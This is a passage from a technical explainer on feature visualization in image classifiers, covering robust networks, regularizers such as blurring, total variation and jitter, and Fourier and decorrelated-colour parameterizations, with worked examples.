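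With the ordinary network, the activations rose easily, but the images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting point. With the robust network, recognizable features such as stripes and red limbs appeared. A component produced the same concept from different starting images, and the concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the search. The networks differed in a similar way when the goal was to match the activations of a target photograph. The ordinary network's activations could come close to the target's with hardly any change to the starting image, but the robust network's came close only after the image had changed by much more than the length used in training.

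In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated whole images by raising the class scores of a robust ResNet-50. Each search started from a random image with the average colours and coarse layout of the class, and could change that image by a Euclidean distance of at most 40. Some of the realism therefore came from statistics of real photographs. The images scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another network classifies confidently and into varied classes. BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233.1. But the images did much worse on FID, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to raise the confidence of other networks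 too, so the high Inception Score is weak evidence of realism.

In the same work, a classifier trained to tell horses from zebras, and to be robust to a different kind of small change, didn't produce plausible horses. Robust training evidently doesn't make every picture look the way people expect. The failure seems to have exposed a shortcut in which the classifier associated "horse" with blue sky.

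The comparison of the two ResNet-50 networks is evidence against strides and pooling being the main cause, because both networks have the same ones. They probably still add to the noise, and robust training may have produced weights that reduce their effect. Architecture also matters in some way that robustness doesn't explain. Engstrom and colleagues note that VGG networks tend to give better visualizations than other ordinary classifiers, but their VGG16 was almost as easy to fool as the ordinary ResNet-50. Under attack on ImageNet, the VGG16 had 0.35% accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 0.13%.

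The lack of unnatural training images is a somewhat better explanation. Adversarial training supplies such images, but all of them are close to photographs. If the network's behaviour elsewhere stayed unconstrained, a search from random noise should still find static. Instead, the results improve even much further from photographs than the training images are, which suggests that training altered the features the network uses and not just its answers near photographs.

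We would expect this if the noise consists of many small effects that add up, or of predictive patterns too faint to see. Adversarial training works against both, so the robust visualizations can't distinguish between the two explanations. They could also both be true. Adding up many small effects explains how a faint pattern can have a large effect, and the pattern's predictive value would explain why training produced weights that match it. The experiment with mislabelled photographs independently supports the claim that the patterns are predictive, because faint effects without any predictive value could not have taught a new network to classify real images.

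### Does removing the noise hide part of what the network does?

*Feature Visualization* describes the static as "kind of cheating" because it activates neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. On this view, a researcher who wants to know how a network handles photographs should remove the static, and can legitimately use penalties or random transformations to do so. Ilyas and colleagues object that these tools hide features that are predictive and meaningful to the network. If they are right, a clean picture shows only the part of a unit's behaviour that a person can recognize.

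Which side of the disagreement is right depends on whether the patterns in the static also affect the unit when it processes real photographs. For the made-up unit above they do, and a smoothness penalty strong enough to remove the static would remove everything the unit responds to. The static would still mislead a viewer about the pattern's strength in photographs, where its contrast is always much lower. Removing a grid caused by strides, by contrast, hides nothing that the network has learned. An unconstrained image of a real unit probably mixes both kinds of pattern with others, and a viewer can't tell the proportions by looking at it.

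Engstrom and colleagues avoid this choice by training the network to be robust. They argue that building assumptions about natural images into the search makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which come from the assumptions. When they applied random shifts and rotations to an ordinary VGG16, the pictures improved but remained much less recognizable than those from the robust network. Robust training builds in the assumption about what people can see before the search begins, so the picture can be faithful to the network.

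A robust network is a different network, so someone who needs to understand an ordinary one already in use can't substitute a robust one and assume that its units do the same things. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary one. Lost predictive features could explain part of the gap, but adversarial training is also a harder problem for a network of the same size, and the figures don't show how much each contributes. Accuracy may fall less with weaker adversarial training. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a classifier trained against smaller changes, which keeps high accuracy and can still guide image synthesis, although the method also relies on a mask to control the result.

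For an ordinary network, the direct test would be to remove the fine patterns from real photographs and measure how much the unit's activation falls. If the activation hardly changes, the regularized picture has lost little of what activates the unit. If it falls sharply, the picture may still show something the unit responds to, such as fur or a wheel, while leaving out much of what activates it.

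## Which penalties and random transformations suppress the noise?

The remedies for the noise, called regularizers, differ mainly in how much they restrict the image. *Feature Visualization* places them on a range from unconstrained search to dataset examples, which are real photographs. Penalties on high frequencies, random transformations of the image, and models that have learned what photographs look like fall in between, in order from weak to strong. Weak regularizers allow patterns that never occur in photographs, while strong ones give more realistic pictures but bring back the ambiguity in the example of the bird on the branch.

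Penalties and random transformations rely on only simple assumptions about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Each assumption is wrong for some of the things a unit may respond to, so each method also weakens some genuine features.

### Penalties on pixel size

The penalty of Simonyan and colleagues is λ times the squared length of the image. It pulls every pixel value towards zero by the same proportion, so Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, implement it by shrinking the pixel values slightly after each step, x ← (1 − θ)x. This tends to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but the search fails if θ is too large.

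This penalty depends on the size of the pixel values, not their positions. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into unrecognizable static leaves the penalty unchanged, so on its own it can't separate pictures from noise.

Mahendran and Vedaldi use a steeper version, the average of (s/B)⁶ over all pixels, where s is the length of a pixel's colour vector, measured from the mean colour, and B = 80 is its typical value. A pixel at half the typical length adds 1/64 to the sum, and one at twice the typical length adds 64. They also forbid lengths above 160, but this limit wasn't enough by itself because pixels tended to drift to the extremes. Networks without normalization layers need some restriction of this kind because their activations grow in proportion to the range of pixel values.

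The drawback is that the image can show less contrast than the unit responds to most strongly. For a unit that responds to small highlights, such as the reflection in an eye, the image would lose some of the brightness that activates the unit.

Yosinski and colleagues also tried setting unimportant pixels to exactly zero. Even when a few pixels already show the object, the gradient is rarely zero elsewhere, so the search fills the rest of the image with patterns that each add a little. One version of their method removes the pixels with the smallest values. Another removes those that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would take one forward pass per pixel, or 51,529 passes for their images of 227 × 227 pixels, so they estimate it from the gradient:

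contribution of a pixel ≈ |Σ_c x_c · ∂a/∂x_c|, where c runs over the three colours

This makes the background cleaner, but it also removes any real feature made up of many faint contributions, such as a wide area of weak texture.

### Penalties on differences between neighbours

Total variation measures how much an image changes from one pixel to the next. For a greyscale image with pixel values x[i, j], Mahendran and Vedaldi's version is, up to a constant,

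TV(x) = Σᵢⱼ ((x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])² + (x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])²)^(β/2)

and a colour image adds this up over the three colours. In a single row of pixels, β = 1 gives the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours and β = 2 the sum of the squared differences. The choice makes a large difference to edges, as three rows of four pixels show.

| Row | Absolute differences (β = 1) | Squared differences (β = 2) |
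|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Edge: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Both versions penalize the alternating row most. The absolute version penalizes a sharp edge and a gradual ramp equally, because only the total rise counts. The squared version penalizes the edge three times as much as the three-step ramp and ten times as much as a ten-step ramp, so it blurs real edges along with the noise.

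Mahendran and Vedaldi still chose β = 2 as their default because β = 1 produced isolated bright or dark spikes when they inverted a layer of AlexNet. In two dimensions, the absolute version (β = 1) penalizes a sharp change roughly in proportion to its height and the length of its boundary. Where the activations depend mainly on a few scattered pixels, changing only those pixels keeps the penalty lowest, since a single pixel has the shortest possible boundary. Both β = 1.5 and β = 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier. The absolute version is also harder to optimize because its gradient is undefined wherever a pixel equals its neighbours, so the software has to add a small constant or use a more complicated algorithm (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018, *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*).

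Neither version of the penalty can distinguish noise from fine texture. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3 whether it is an artifact of a stride or part of a wire mesh. For a unit that detects mesh, fur or woven fabric, the optimized image will therefore show a coarser pattern than the one the unit responds to most.

The penalty is easier to rule out as the cause of other effects in the image. Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions contained large green regions. Their penalty treats all colour channels alike, so they concluded that the green probably came from the networks.

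### Blurring at every step

One can blur the image slightly during the search instead of adding a penalty to the objective. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights decrease with distance at a rate set by the blur's width σ.

A Gaussian blur weakens high frequencies most. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, each with a frequency f in cycles per pixel. The highest frequency is 1/2, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. A blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor m(f) ≈ exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 1, about 1% of the one-pixel alternation remains, compared with 29% of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels and 93% of one that repeats every 16.

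Blurring at every step is equivalent to a penalty that depends on frequency. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues writes the update as

x ← blur(x) + η∇a(x)

For a single wave, let X be its strength in the image and A its strength in the gradient. The update is then

X ← mX + ηA = X + η(A − wX), where w = (1 − m)/η

A penalty of ½wX² would contribute exactly the term −wX to the gradient, so blurring penalizes every wave with its own weight w. For low frequencies, 1 − m grows with f², as does the sum of squared differences, so Baust and colleagues can treat blurring as a convenient way to apply the β = 2 penalty. Like that penalty, blurring also softens real edges.

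The formula also shows why blurring favours coarse patterns so strongly. If the gradient adds the same amount to every wave at each step, each wave grows until the blur removes as much as the gradient adds, at X = ηA/(1 − m). With σ = 1, the wave that repeats every 16 pixels grows to about 13 times the size of a single step, while the one-pixel alternation barely exceeds the size of one step.

The step size η appears in the denominator of w, so halving it doubles the effective penalty. Nguyen and colleagues used this in their 2014 work on fooling images. They combined a blur of radius 0.3 after every step with a decay of 0.001, and set the smallest 20% of pixels to zero. They then obtained far stronger regularization by lowering the step size and blurring slightly more. Readers therefore can't tell much about the strength of the regularization from a published blur width unless they also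 know the step size.

The result also depends on whether one blurs each update or the accumulated image. Baust and colleagues tested this by maximizing the "king crab" output of the VGG19 network. When they blurred only the updates, the pictures contained only fine detail. Blurring the image itself gave both coarse and fine detail, and some of these pictures also showed people holding the crab, as in ImageNet photographs. Someone who saw only the pictures with fine detail could wrongly conclude that the people had no effect on the crab score.

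A bilateral filter also averages neighbouring pixels, but it gives less weight to those with very different values, so strong edges stay mostly sharp. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is a slight improvement over ordinary blurring. The filter needs a threshold for what counts as a large difference, and it removes genuine texture with contrast below that threshold while leaving noise above it. For example, if 0 and 1 count as very different, the filter leaves the row 0, 1, 0, 1 almost unchanged, because it averages each pixel mainly with others of the same value. The filter works best when it runs often enough to remove noise that is still faint.

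Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why high frequencies need a correction. They measured the average activations of first-layer edge filters on ImageNet photographs. The five filters tuned to the lowest frequencies averaged 90, and the five tuned to the highest averaged 5.4. To take both groups into account equally, a second-layer unit would need weights about 17 times larger on the high-frequency filters. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would contain too much high-frequency change compared with photographs. If this explanation is right, a frequency penalty partly restores the proportions found in real images and hides less of the network's behaviour than it might seem to.

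### Four styles from one unit

Because the methods interact, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of shrinkage, blurring and the two ways of zeroing pixels, and selected four that complemented each other.

| Shrinkage θ | Blur | Pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | Smallest 50% by value |
| 0.3 | None | Smallest 20% by value |
| 0.0001 | Width 1.0, every 4 steps | None |
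| 0 | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | Smallest 90% by contribution |

They blurred only every fourth step to save computation. One blur of width 1 has the same effect as four of width 0.5.

All four combinations gave recognizable pictures for the "gorilla" output, but in different styles. The first showed a few important regions, the second showed high-frequency patterns, and the third showed broader shapes. Yosinski and colleagues thought the third was the best single choice and used it for most of their other pictures, but they recommended looking at all four.

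Since the network and the unit were the same each time, the differences in style must come from the regularizers or the random starts. The features that all four pictures share are more likely to come from the unit. But Yosinski and colleagues picked the combinations by looking at the results, so any aspect of the unit that produces unrecognizable pictures was unlikely to appear.

### Why random shifts work

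Transformation robustness replaces the activation of one image with its average over many slightly altered copies:

maximize the average of a(T(x)) over random transformations T

Computing the full average at every step would be slow, so each step applies one randomly chosen transformation to the image and follows the gradient for that transformed copy. The averaging happens over the course of the search. The simplest transformation is a shift by a few pixels, known as jitter.

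Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of a row of pixels, Σ w[u] x[u], and suppose the row shifts by 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability. The average activation is

½ Σ w[u] x[u] + ½ Σ w[u] x[u+1] = Σ w[u] · (x[u] + x[u+1])/2

The unit thus behaves as if each pixel were averaged with its neighbour. The alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes ½ everywhere, so the search gains nothing by adding it. Averaging over the two shifts multiplies the amplitude of a wave of f cycles per pixel by |cos(πf)|. This factor is 0 for the alternating row, 0.71 for a wave that repeats every 4 pixels, and 0.98 for one that repeats every 16. The 2, 1, 2, 1 pattern that a stride of 2 leaves in the gradient averages out to 1.5.

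Unlike blurring, jitter changes only the gradient. In this example, the gradient contains no one-pixel alternation, so any alternation in the starting noise remains. This may be one reason that, according to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations are very effective but work especially well with a general penalty on high frequencies.

With T possible shifts, from 0 to T − 1 pixels, the factor becomes |sin(πfT) / (T sin(πf))|. Mahendran and Vedaldi set T to a quarter of the distance between neighbouring neurons' receptive fields. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer that distance is 16 pixels, so T = 4. By the formula, these shifts completely remove grids that repeat every 2 or 4 pixels, but keep 65% of a grid that repeats every 8 pixels and 91% of one that repeats every 16.

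The derivation is only approximate for deep networks because it assumes that the same weights apply to every shifted copy, and a shift can switch neurons on or off, which changes the weights. For example, let s be the brightness of the odd pixels in a row minus that of the even pixels. One neuron outputs max(0, s), another outputs max(0, −s), and a unit adds the two. Shifting an alternating pattern by one pixel reverses the sign of s, but the unit's activation stays the same because the other neuron now outputs the same value. Averaging over shifts then removes none of the alternation, although it would remove all of it if the unit were a single weighted sum of the pixels.

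Jitter can therefore leave a fine texture intact if the network detects it at every position, whereas blurring would weaken it. Mahendran and Vedaldi's results fit this explanation better than the linear calculation. When they maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" output, jitter made the structures larger and crisper rather than blurrier. They suggest that jitter compensates for the coarse sampling in the network's first layers by filling in the gradient between the sampled pixels.

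Jitter suppresses sensitivity to exact position. When the objective is a single neuron, its receptive field stays in place while the image moves, so the pattern has to excite the neuron from several positions. If the neuron needs a thin line at one place, the search tends to produce a wider line or several parallel ones.

### Scaling, rotation and the 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combines shifts with small changes of size and angle. At each of the 2,560 steps, it applies the following transformations in order before computing the gradient:

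1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

Adam, with a step size of 0.05, updates the image's frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its pixels, so the transformations alone don't account for the quality of the results.

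The first shift can cover a full step of GoogLeNet's 14 × 14 grid, since 224/14 = 16 pixels. Scaling and rotation move points near the edges more than points near the centre. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 5% change of scale moves the middle of one side by 5.6 pixels and a 5° rotation moves it by 9.8 pixels, but neither moves the centre. Shifting the image first varies which part of it lies at the centre. Scaling and rotation also place most pixels between positions on the original pixel grid, so the software must interpolate. With linear interpolation, a point halfway between two pixels gets their average, which again multiplies each wave by |cos(πf)|.

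Random rotation can hide how precisely a unit is tuned to orientation. Suppose a neuron with a receptive field 51 pixels wide detects vertical stripes 4 pixels apart. A rotation of 5° moves the ends of the stripes sideways by about 2.2 pixels, more than half the spacing, so bright stripes end up where the neuron responds to dark ones. Stripes 20 pixels apart would hardly be affected. The search therefore tends towards coarser stripes, even if the neuron responds most strongly to fine ones at an exact angle. Random scaling similarly hides a preference for an exact size.

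Similar methods remain in use for newer kinds of units. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, visualized sparse autoencoder features of ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, by maximizing

a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

with 16 pixels of grey padding, shifts of 8 pixels, random scaling and rotation, and a crop back to 224 × 224 pixels. For a feature associated with golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the noise first, followed by objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. At least in this case, the penalties and transformations left a fairly fine texture visible.

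Penalties and random transformations don't always remove the noise. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied such methods to networks trained by reinforcement learning to control an agent. Blurring combined with random scaling and shifting worked best, but some high-frequency patterns from strided convolutions remained. The optimization ran for only 20 steps, so the random transformations had little chance to average out.

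### Many fragments or one object

Images optimized for a class often stay fragmented even when the noise is gone. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that hand-written penalties reproduce only the local statistics of photographs. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels can be the same for one whole bell pepper as for several separate pieces with the same total outline length.

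Regularizers encourage smoothness, so larger structures in the images are better evidence about the network than smoothness is. Yosinski and colleagues produced images of beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels, although their regularizers contained no information about how distant pixels should relate. They concluded that the classifier had learned something about the overall form of objects as well as the local details that distinguish them.

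Very strong smoothing can reduce the number of fragments. In preliminary experiments for *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) noticed that it tended to produce a single blurry object in the middle of the image. They started with strong smoothing and then sharpened the result, updating pixels near the centre more often than those near the edges. The images had far fewer duplicated fragments and looked more like the training photographs, most of which show one central object. But this method would also weaken genuine repetition, such as the rows of fruit that activate a "grocery store" output. It also favours the centre whatever the unit responds to, so a single centred object in such an image is not evidence that the unit responds more strongly to one object than to many.

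## What changes when the image is described by frequencies and decorrelated colours?

The search can adjust any set of numbers from which a differentiable calculation produces the image, because backpropagation can continue from the pixels through that calculation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of pixel values. These can represent practically every image that pixels can, and the objective stays the same. The resulting pictures still differ greatly, because each step moves the image in a different direction than a step on pixel values would.

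### An image as a sum of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with its own direction, frequency, strength and position (phase). From here on, frequency means cycles across the whole image, so an image 224 pixels wide has frequencies of up to 112 in each direction. The waves contain the same information as the pixels, so the inverse transform recovers the image exactly. Low frequencies make up the gradual changes in the overall pattern. High frequencies make up the abrupt changes at edges, noisy pixels and details, according to the software documentation of NI, which makes measurement equipment.

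With only two pixels, the transform reduces to a sum and a difference:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so u varies much more than v. If each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of u is 1.9 and that of v is 0.1. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the two pixels' variances, which are equal, so u and v are uncorrelated.

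*Feature Visualization* says that an image's Fourier coefficients are independent as long as the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is the same everywhere in the image. Strictly speaking, this condition makes them uncorrelated, which is weaker than independent. A sharp edge requires many waves to line up at one place, and correlations between pairs of coefficients don't capture this alignment. An image can therefore have the right strength at every frequency and still look like clouds.

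In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. A wave of frequency 32 has about 1/32 of the strength of a wave of frequency 1 and, because energy is the square of strength, about 1/1,024 of its energy. Most of a photograph's energy is therefore at low frequencies.

### Two factors of s

Let F be the Fourier transform and let s contain one positive factor for each frequency. The parameterization is

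x = F⁻¹(s · z)

and the search changes z. Write X = s · z for the spectrum of the image and G for the spectrum of the pixel gradient ∇a(x). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is s · G, so a step of gradient ascent is

z ← z + η s · G

Multiplying both sides by s gives the change in the image:

X ← X + η s² · G

One factor of s comes from the chain rule and the other from turning z back into an image. If s = 1/f and the gradients are equal, the amplitude of a wave of frequency 1 changes 1,024 times as fast as that of a wave of frequency 32.

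Adam reduces this ratio. It divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every entry of z moves by about η per step while its gradient keeps the same sign. Each frequency in the image's spectrum then moves by about ηs per step, so frequency 1 moves only 32 times as fast as frequency 32. This ratio hardly depends on the gradients' sizes. If the gradient at frequency 32 were ten times as large as at frequency 1, the ratio would fall from 1,024 to about 102 under plain gradient ascent but would stay near 32 under Adam.

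When Adam is applied to pixels, its first step changes every pixel by the same amount, however small the pixel's gradient. This is the steepest direction if the size of a step is measured by the largest change to any pixel. *Feature Visualization* compares it with the steepest directions in ordinary pixel space and in the decorrelated space. Equal pixel changes increased the high frequencies, while the decorrelated space reduced them.

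Optimization researchers call this kind of rescaling preconditioning. The two-pixel case shows how it affects a search. If a unit computes 4x₁ − 3x₂ and the penalty is 2.5(x₁² + x₂²), the best image is (0.8, −0.6). Two searches start from zero with η = 0.1. One changes the pixels directly, and the other changes u and v after scaling them to the variances above (s² = 1.9 and 0.1).

| Steps | Image when changing pixels | Image when changing scaled u and v |
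|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, −0.30) | (0.13, 0.06) |
| 10 | (0.80, −0.60) | (0.38, −0.18) |
| 100 | (0.80, −0.60) | (0.80, −0.60) |

The first preconditioned step brightens both pixels, even though brightening the second one lowers the unit's activation. The preconditioned and ordinary searches reach the same image, but the preconditioned one takes much longer because this unit responds most strongly to a fine pattern. For the earlier unit 3x₁ + 4x₂, whose best image is (0.6, 0.8), one preconditioned step gives (0.66, 0.67) and one ordinary step gives (0.30, 0.40). Preconditioning with photograph statistics thus speeds up the search for smooth images and slows it down for other images.

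*Source code for visual.images*, a PyTorch implementation, gives the average brightness the same factor as a wave of frequency 1, because the average has frequency 0 and dividing by f would be impossible. It draws all the starting coefficients from the same random distribution before multiplying them by s. This makes the starting image look like soft clouds instead of static, which also favours coarse patterns. After the inverse transform and the colour step, a sigmoid squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is steepest at mid-grey, so pixels that are already nearly black or white change slowly.

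### Earlier methods that changed the gradient

People used preconditioning before anyone described it in terms of Fourier coefficients. *Feature Visualization* credits Øygard with introducing gradient blurring in 2015. This method blurs each update before adding it to the image, which multiplies a wave's gradient by the blur's factor m. By the derivation above, this is the same as changing Fourier coefficients with s² = m.

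Blurring the image itself limits how large each wave can grow, but blurring the gradient doesn't. With a blur of one pixel's width and a gradient that stays constant for 1,000 steps, gradient blurring lets a wave that repeats every 16 pixels grow to about 930 times the size of a single unblurred step, compared with about 7 times for a pattern that alternates every pixel. Fine patterns therefore grow more slowly, but without a limit. Gradient blurring also doesn't guarantee coarse patterns, as the "king crab" pictures of Baust and colleagues showed.

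Laplacian-pyramid normalization, which Mordvintsev introduced in 2016, adapts to the gradient by splitting it into bands of coarser and finer detail, dividing each band by its own typical size, and adding the bands back together. If the finest band starts eight times as strong as the coarsest, the two end up equally strong. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an adaptive step size in the same space as gradient blurring. According to its contribution notes, Mordvintsev found that normalizing the gradient's frequencies had a radical effect on the pictures, and Olah then recognized the method as adaptive gradient descent in another basis.

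### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform acts on red, green and blue separately, so it does not remove the correlations between them. In photographs the three tend to rise and fall together, because a brighter area usually has more of each.

Let C be the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of the colours and L any matrix for which C = LLᵀ. Write each colour as Lc and let the search change c. If the three entries of c are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the colours have covariance C, as in photographs. For a colour gradient g, the gradient with respect to c is Lᵀg. A step of η in that direction changes the colour by

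L(ηLᵀg) = ηCg

The colour gradient is thus multiplied by C, just as the Fourier factors multiply the spectrum by s². *Feature Visualization* reports measuring the colour correlation in the training set and using a Cholesky decomposition, which produces a triangular L.

The matrix in Lucid, their software, which *Source code for visual.images* also uses, isn't triangular. Each of its columns adds a fixed mixture of red, green and blue:

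| Column of the matrix | Red | Green | Blue | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Overall brightness |
| Second | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | Balance between red and blue |
| Third | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | Balance between green and magenta |

The matrix's name in the code includes "svd_sqrt", which suggests a different calculation, the singular value decomposition. Programmers worked this out in a Stack Overflow thread, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, where one of them found that the matrix gives the same covariance as their own measurements, up to a constant factor. The matrix's three columns are also almost exactly perpendicular, as this method would make them, which supports the explanation. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives correlations of about 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and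 blue.

The discrepancy between article and code does not affect plain gradient ascent, because the step depends on L only through C, and every valid L gives the same C. For a unit that responds only to red, g = (1, 0, 0), and the step is proportional to (0.076, 0.069, 0.063). The ascent therefore begins by turning the image a lighter, slightly reddish grey.

Under Adam, the choice of L matters because Adam rescales each entry of c separately. For the same red detector, Adam's first step is proportional to (0.37, 0.22, 0.21) with Lucid's matrix and to (0.28, 0.25, 0.23) with the Cholesky matrix for the same C, so Lucid's version adds red noticeably faster. Someone who follows the article instead of the code could therefore get greyer pictures after the same number of steps, even with the same network and unit.

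The code also divides the matrix by the length of its longest column, about 0.46, which puzzled the people in the thread. This scales every colour change equally, so it acts much like a larger step size and doesn't affect the balance between colours.

Colour decorrelation makes brightness change faster than the other colour components. With Lucid's matrix, brightness changes about 56 times as fast as the contrast between green and magenta under plain gradient ascent, and about 7.5 times as fast under Adam. Colours may therefore look muted only because the search stopped early.

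### A faster search or a different result?

The Fourier parameterization adds no penalty on high frequencies to the objective, and the objective's local maxima don't depend on how the image is described. Later papers nevertheless often describe the parameterization as a way to suppress noise. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, credit it with reducing adversarial noise, and Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, say its purpose is to penalize high frequencies.

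This holds only if any limit on the image is part of the objective or the parameterization. Rescaling the image to a fixed length after each preconditioned step can change where the search ends. For the unit 4x₁ − 3x₂ and a length of 1, it ends at (0.91, 0.42), where the activation is 2.4, instead of at (0.8, −0.6), where the activation is 5.

Even with the maxima unchanged, preconditioning can affect which one the search reaches. Suppose a unit responds to a coarse pattern of strength u and to a fine pattern of strength v, but each weakens the response to the other:

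a = u² + v² − ½(u⁴ + v⁴) − 2u²v²

For patterns of positive strength, the two maxima are equally high: the coarse pattern alone at (1, 0) and the fine pattern alone at (0, 1). From (0.2, 0.4), ordinary gradient ascent ends at the fine pattern, which was stronger at the start. If the coarse pattern's strength changes 19 times as fast, as u does relative to v in the two-pixel example, ascent from the same point ends at the coarse pattern.

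Whether this happens in real networks is unresolved. Olah and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is very slowly approaching a similar result. But when they switched off all other regularizers, preconditioning seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it leads to different maxima. They also found the two searches hard to compare fairly because their best settings differ.

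The second observation could occur even if preconditioning leads to the same maximum. A search that changes high frequencies slowly will show less noise at any step, though the noise may still appear later. One could test this by continuing the search from a finished preconditioned image, but on its pixels, with the same objective and no regularizer. If noise appeared and the activation rose steadily, the clean image would have been only a stage on the way to a maximum. If the image stayed almost the same, preconditioning would have led to a different maximum.

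Fel and colleagues provide some evidence that the Fourier parameterization only delays the noise. They used it to maximize the class logits of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, with ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than the ImageNet training photographs. They didn't see this with older networks such as LeNet and VGG, and their own method prevents it by fixing the strength of every wave and optimizing only the phase. The 1/f factors evidently can't suppress high frequencies when the gradient towards them is strong enough. A clean picture from GoogLeNet therefore depends on that network's gradients and on when the search stops, as well as on the parameterization.

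Style transfer, which optimizes an image to combine the content of one picture with the style of another, gives some evidence of the practical benefit. It had worked well almost only with VGG networks, but *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) reports that using scaled Fourier coefficients made it work with a network that had otherwise given unattractive results. According to the article, checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks may be part of the difficulty, and slowing the high frequencies would reduce their effect. The article describes the parameterization as the only change, but also notes that its code used random transformations, which not all implementations do. These transformations may also explain some of the improvement over other people's failed attempts.

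### Adding images of several sizes

Adding up images at different resolutions can have much the same effect as Fourier scaling. For an image of 8 × 8 pixels, the search could adjust the values in four grids, of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8. The image would be the sum of these grids, each enlarged to full size by repeating its values. The value in the coarsest grid affects all 64 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of 64 pixel gradients. Each value in the successively finer grids affects 16, 4 and 1 pixels.

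A gradient that is the same at every pixel moves all four grids, so the image changes by 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 times the ordinary pixel step. A gradient that is positive on the left half and negative on the right cancels out in the coarsest grid, which leaves a factor of 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. The factor is 5 for stripes two pixels wide and 1 for a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Each time the pattern becomes twice as fine, the factor falls to about a quarter, as s² does when s = 1/f.

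Adam weakens the effect here too, because each grid that receives any gradient moves by about the same amount. The four factors become roughly 4, 3, 2 and 1. But a coarse grid then moves at full speed even when its gradient is weak, as long as the gradient is consistent.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimized a sum of this kind with grids from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. They searched for images that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, would match to a given text. They report that the images look natural and have a spectrum close to that of photographs, even though the method uses no trained image generator. The recognizable content is evidence about CLIP, because the sum contains no information about objects. The natural spectrum is much weaker evidence, because the sum already favours low frequencies in about the same proportion as photographs do.

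A sum can also make several images resemble each other. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* adds one shared image, usually of lower resolution, to a separate full-resolution image for each frame, which helps show gradual transitions between neurons. If a pixel has gradient g₁ in one frame and g₂ in another, the shared image receives g₁ + g₂, so the pixel moves in proportion to 2g₁ + g₂ in the first frame and g₁ + 2g₂ in the second. Preconditioning with a correlation of 0.5 between the two frames would give the same step. Separate searches might put an eye in different places, but the shared image makes them more likely to agree, so the matching layout is not a property of the neurons.

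### Descriptions that leave some images out

Fourier coefficients and sums of grids can still produce static. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, usually can't. This is the kind of pattern-generating network that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for their 2014 fooling images, and the search changes its weights:

(x, y) → CPPN → (red, green, blue)

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* optimizes the CPPN's weights by backpropagating from the unit through the image, instead of using evolution. Changing one weight affects the whole image, so major patterns appear first and fine details later. The trained CPPN can render the image at any resolution.

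CPPN pictures have a distinctive style that the article compares to light projected through prisms. The style depends heavily on the CPPN's design, and deeper CPPNs produce finer detail. If every unit's picture has the same glowing curves, the curves almost certainly come from the CPPN. Excluding static also doesn't ensure that a picture is recognizable, as the evolved fooling images showed.

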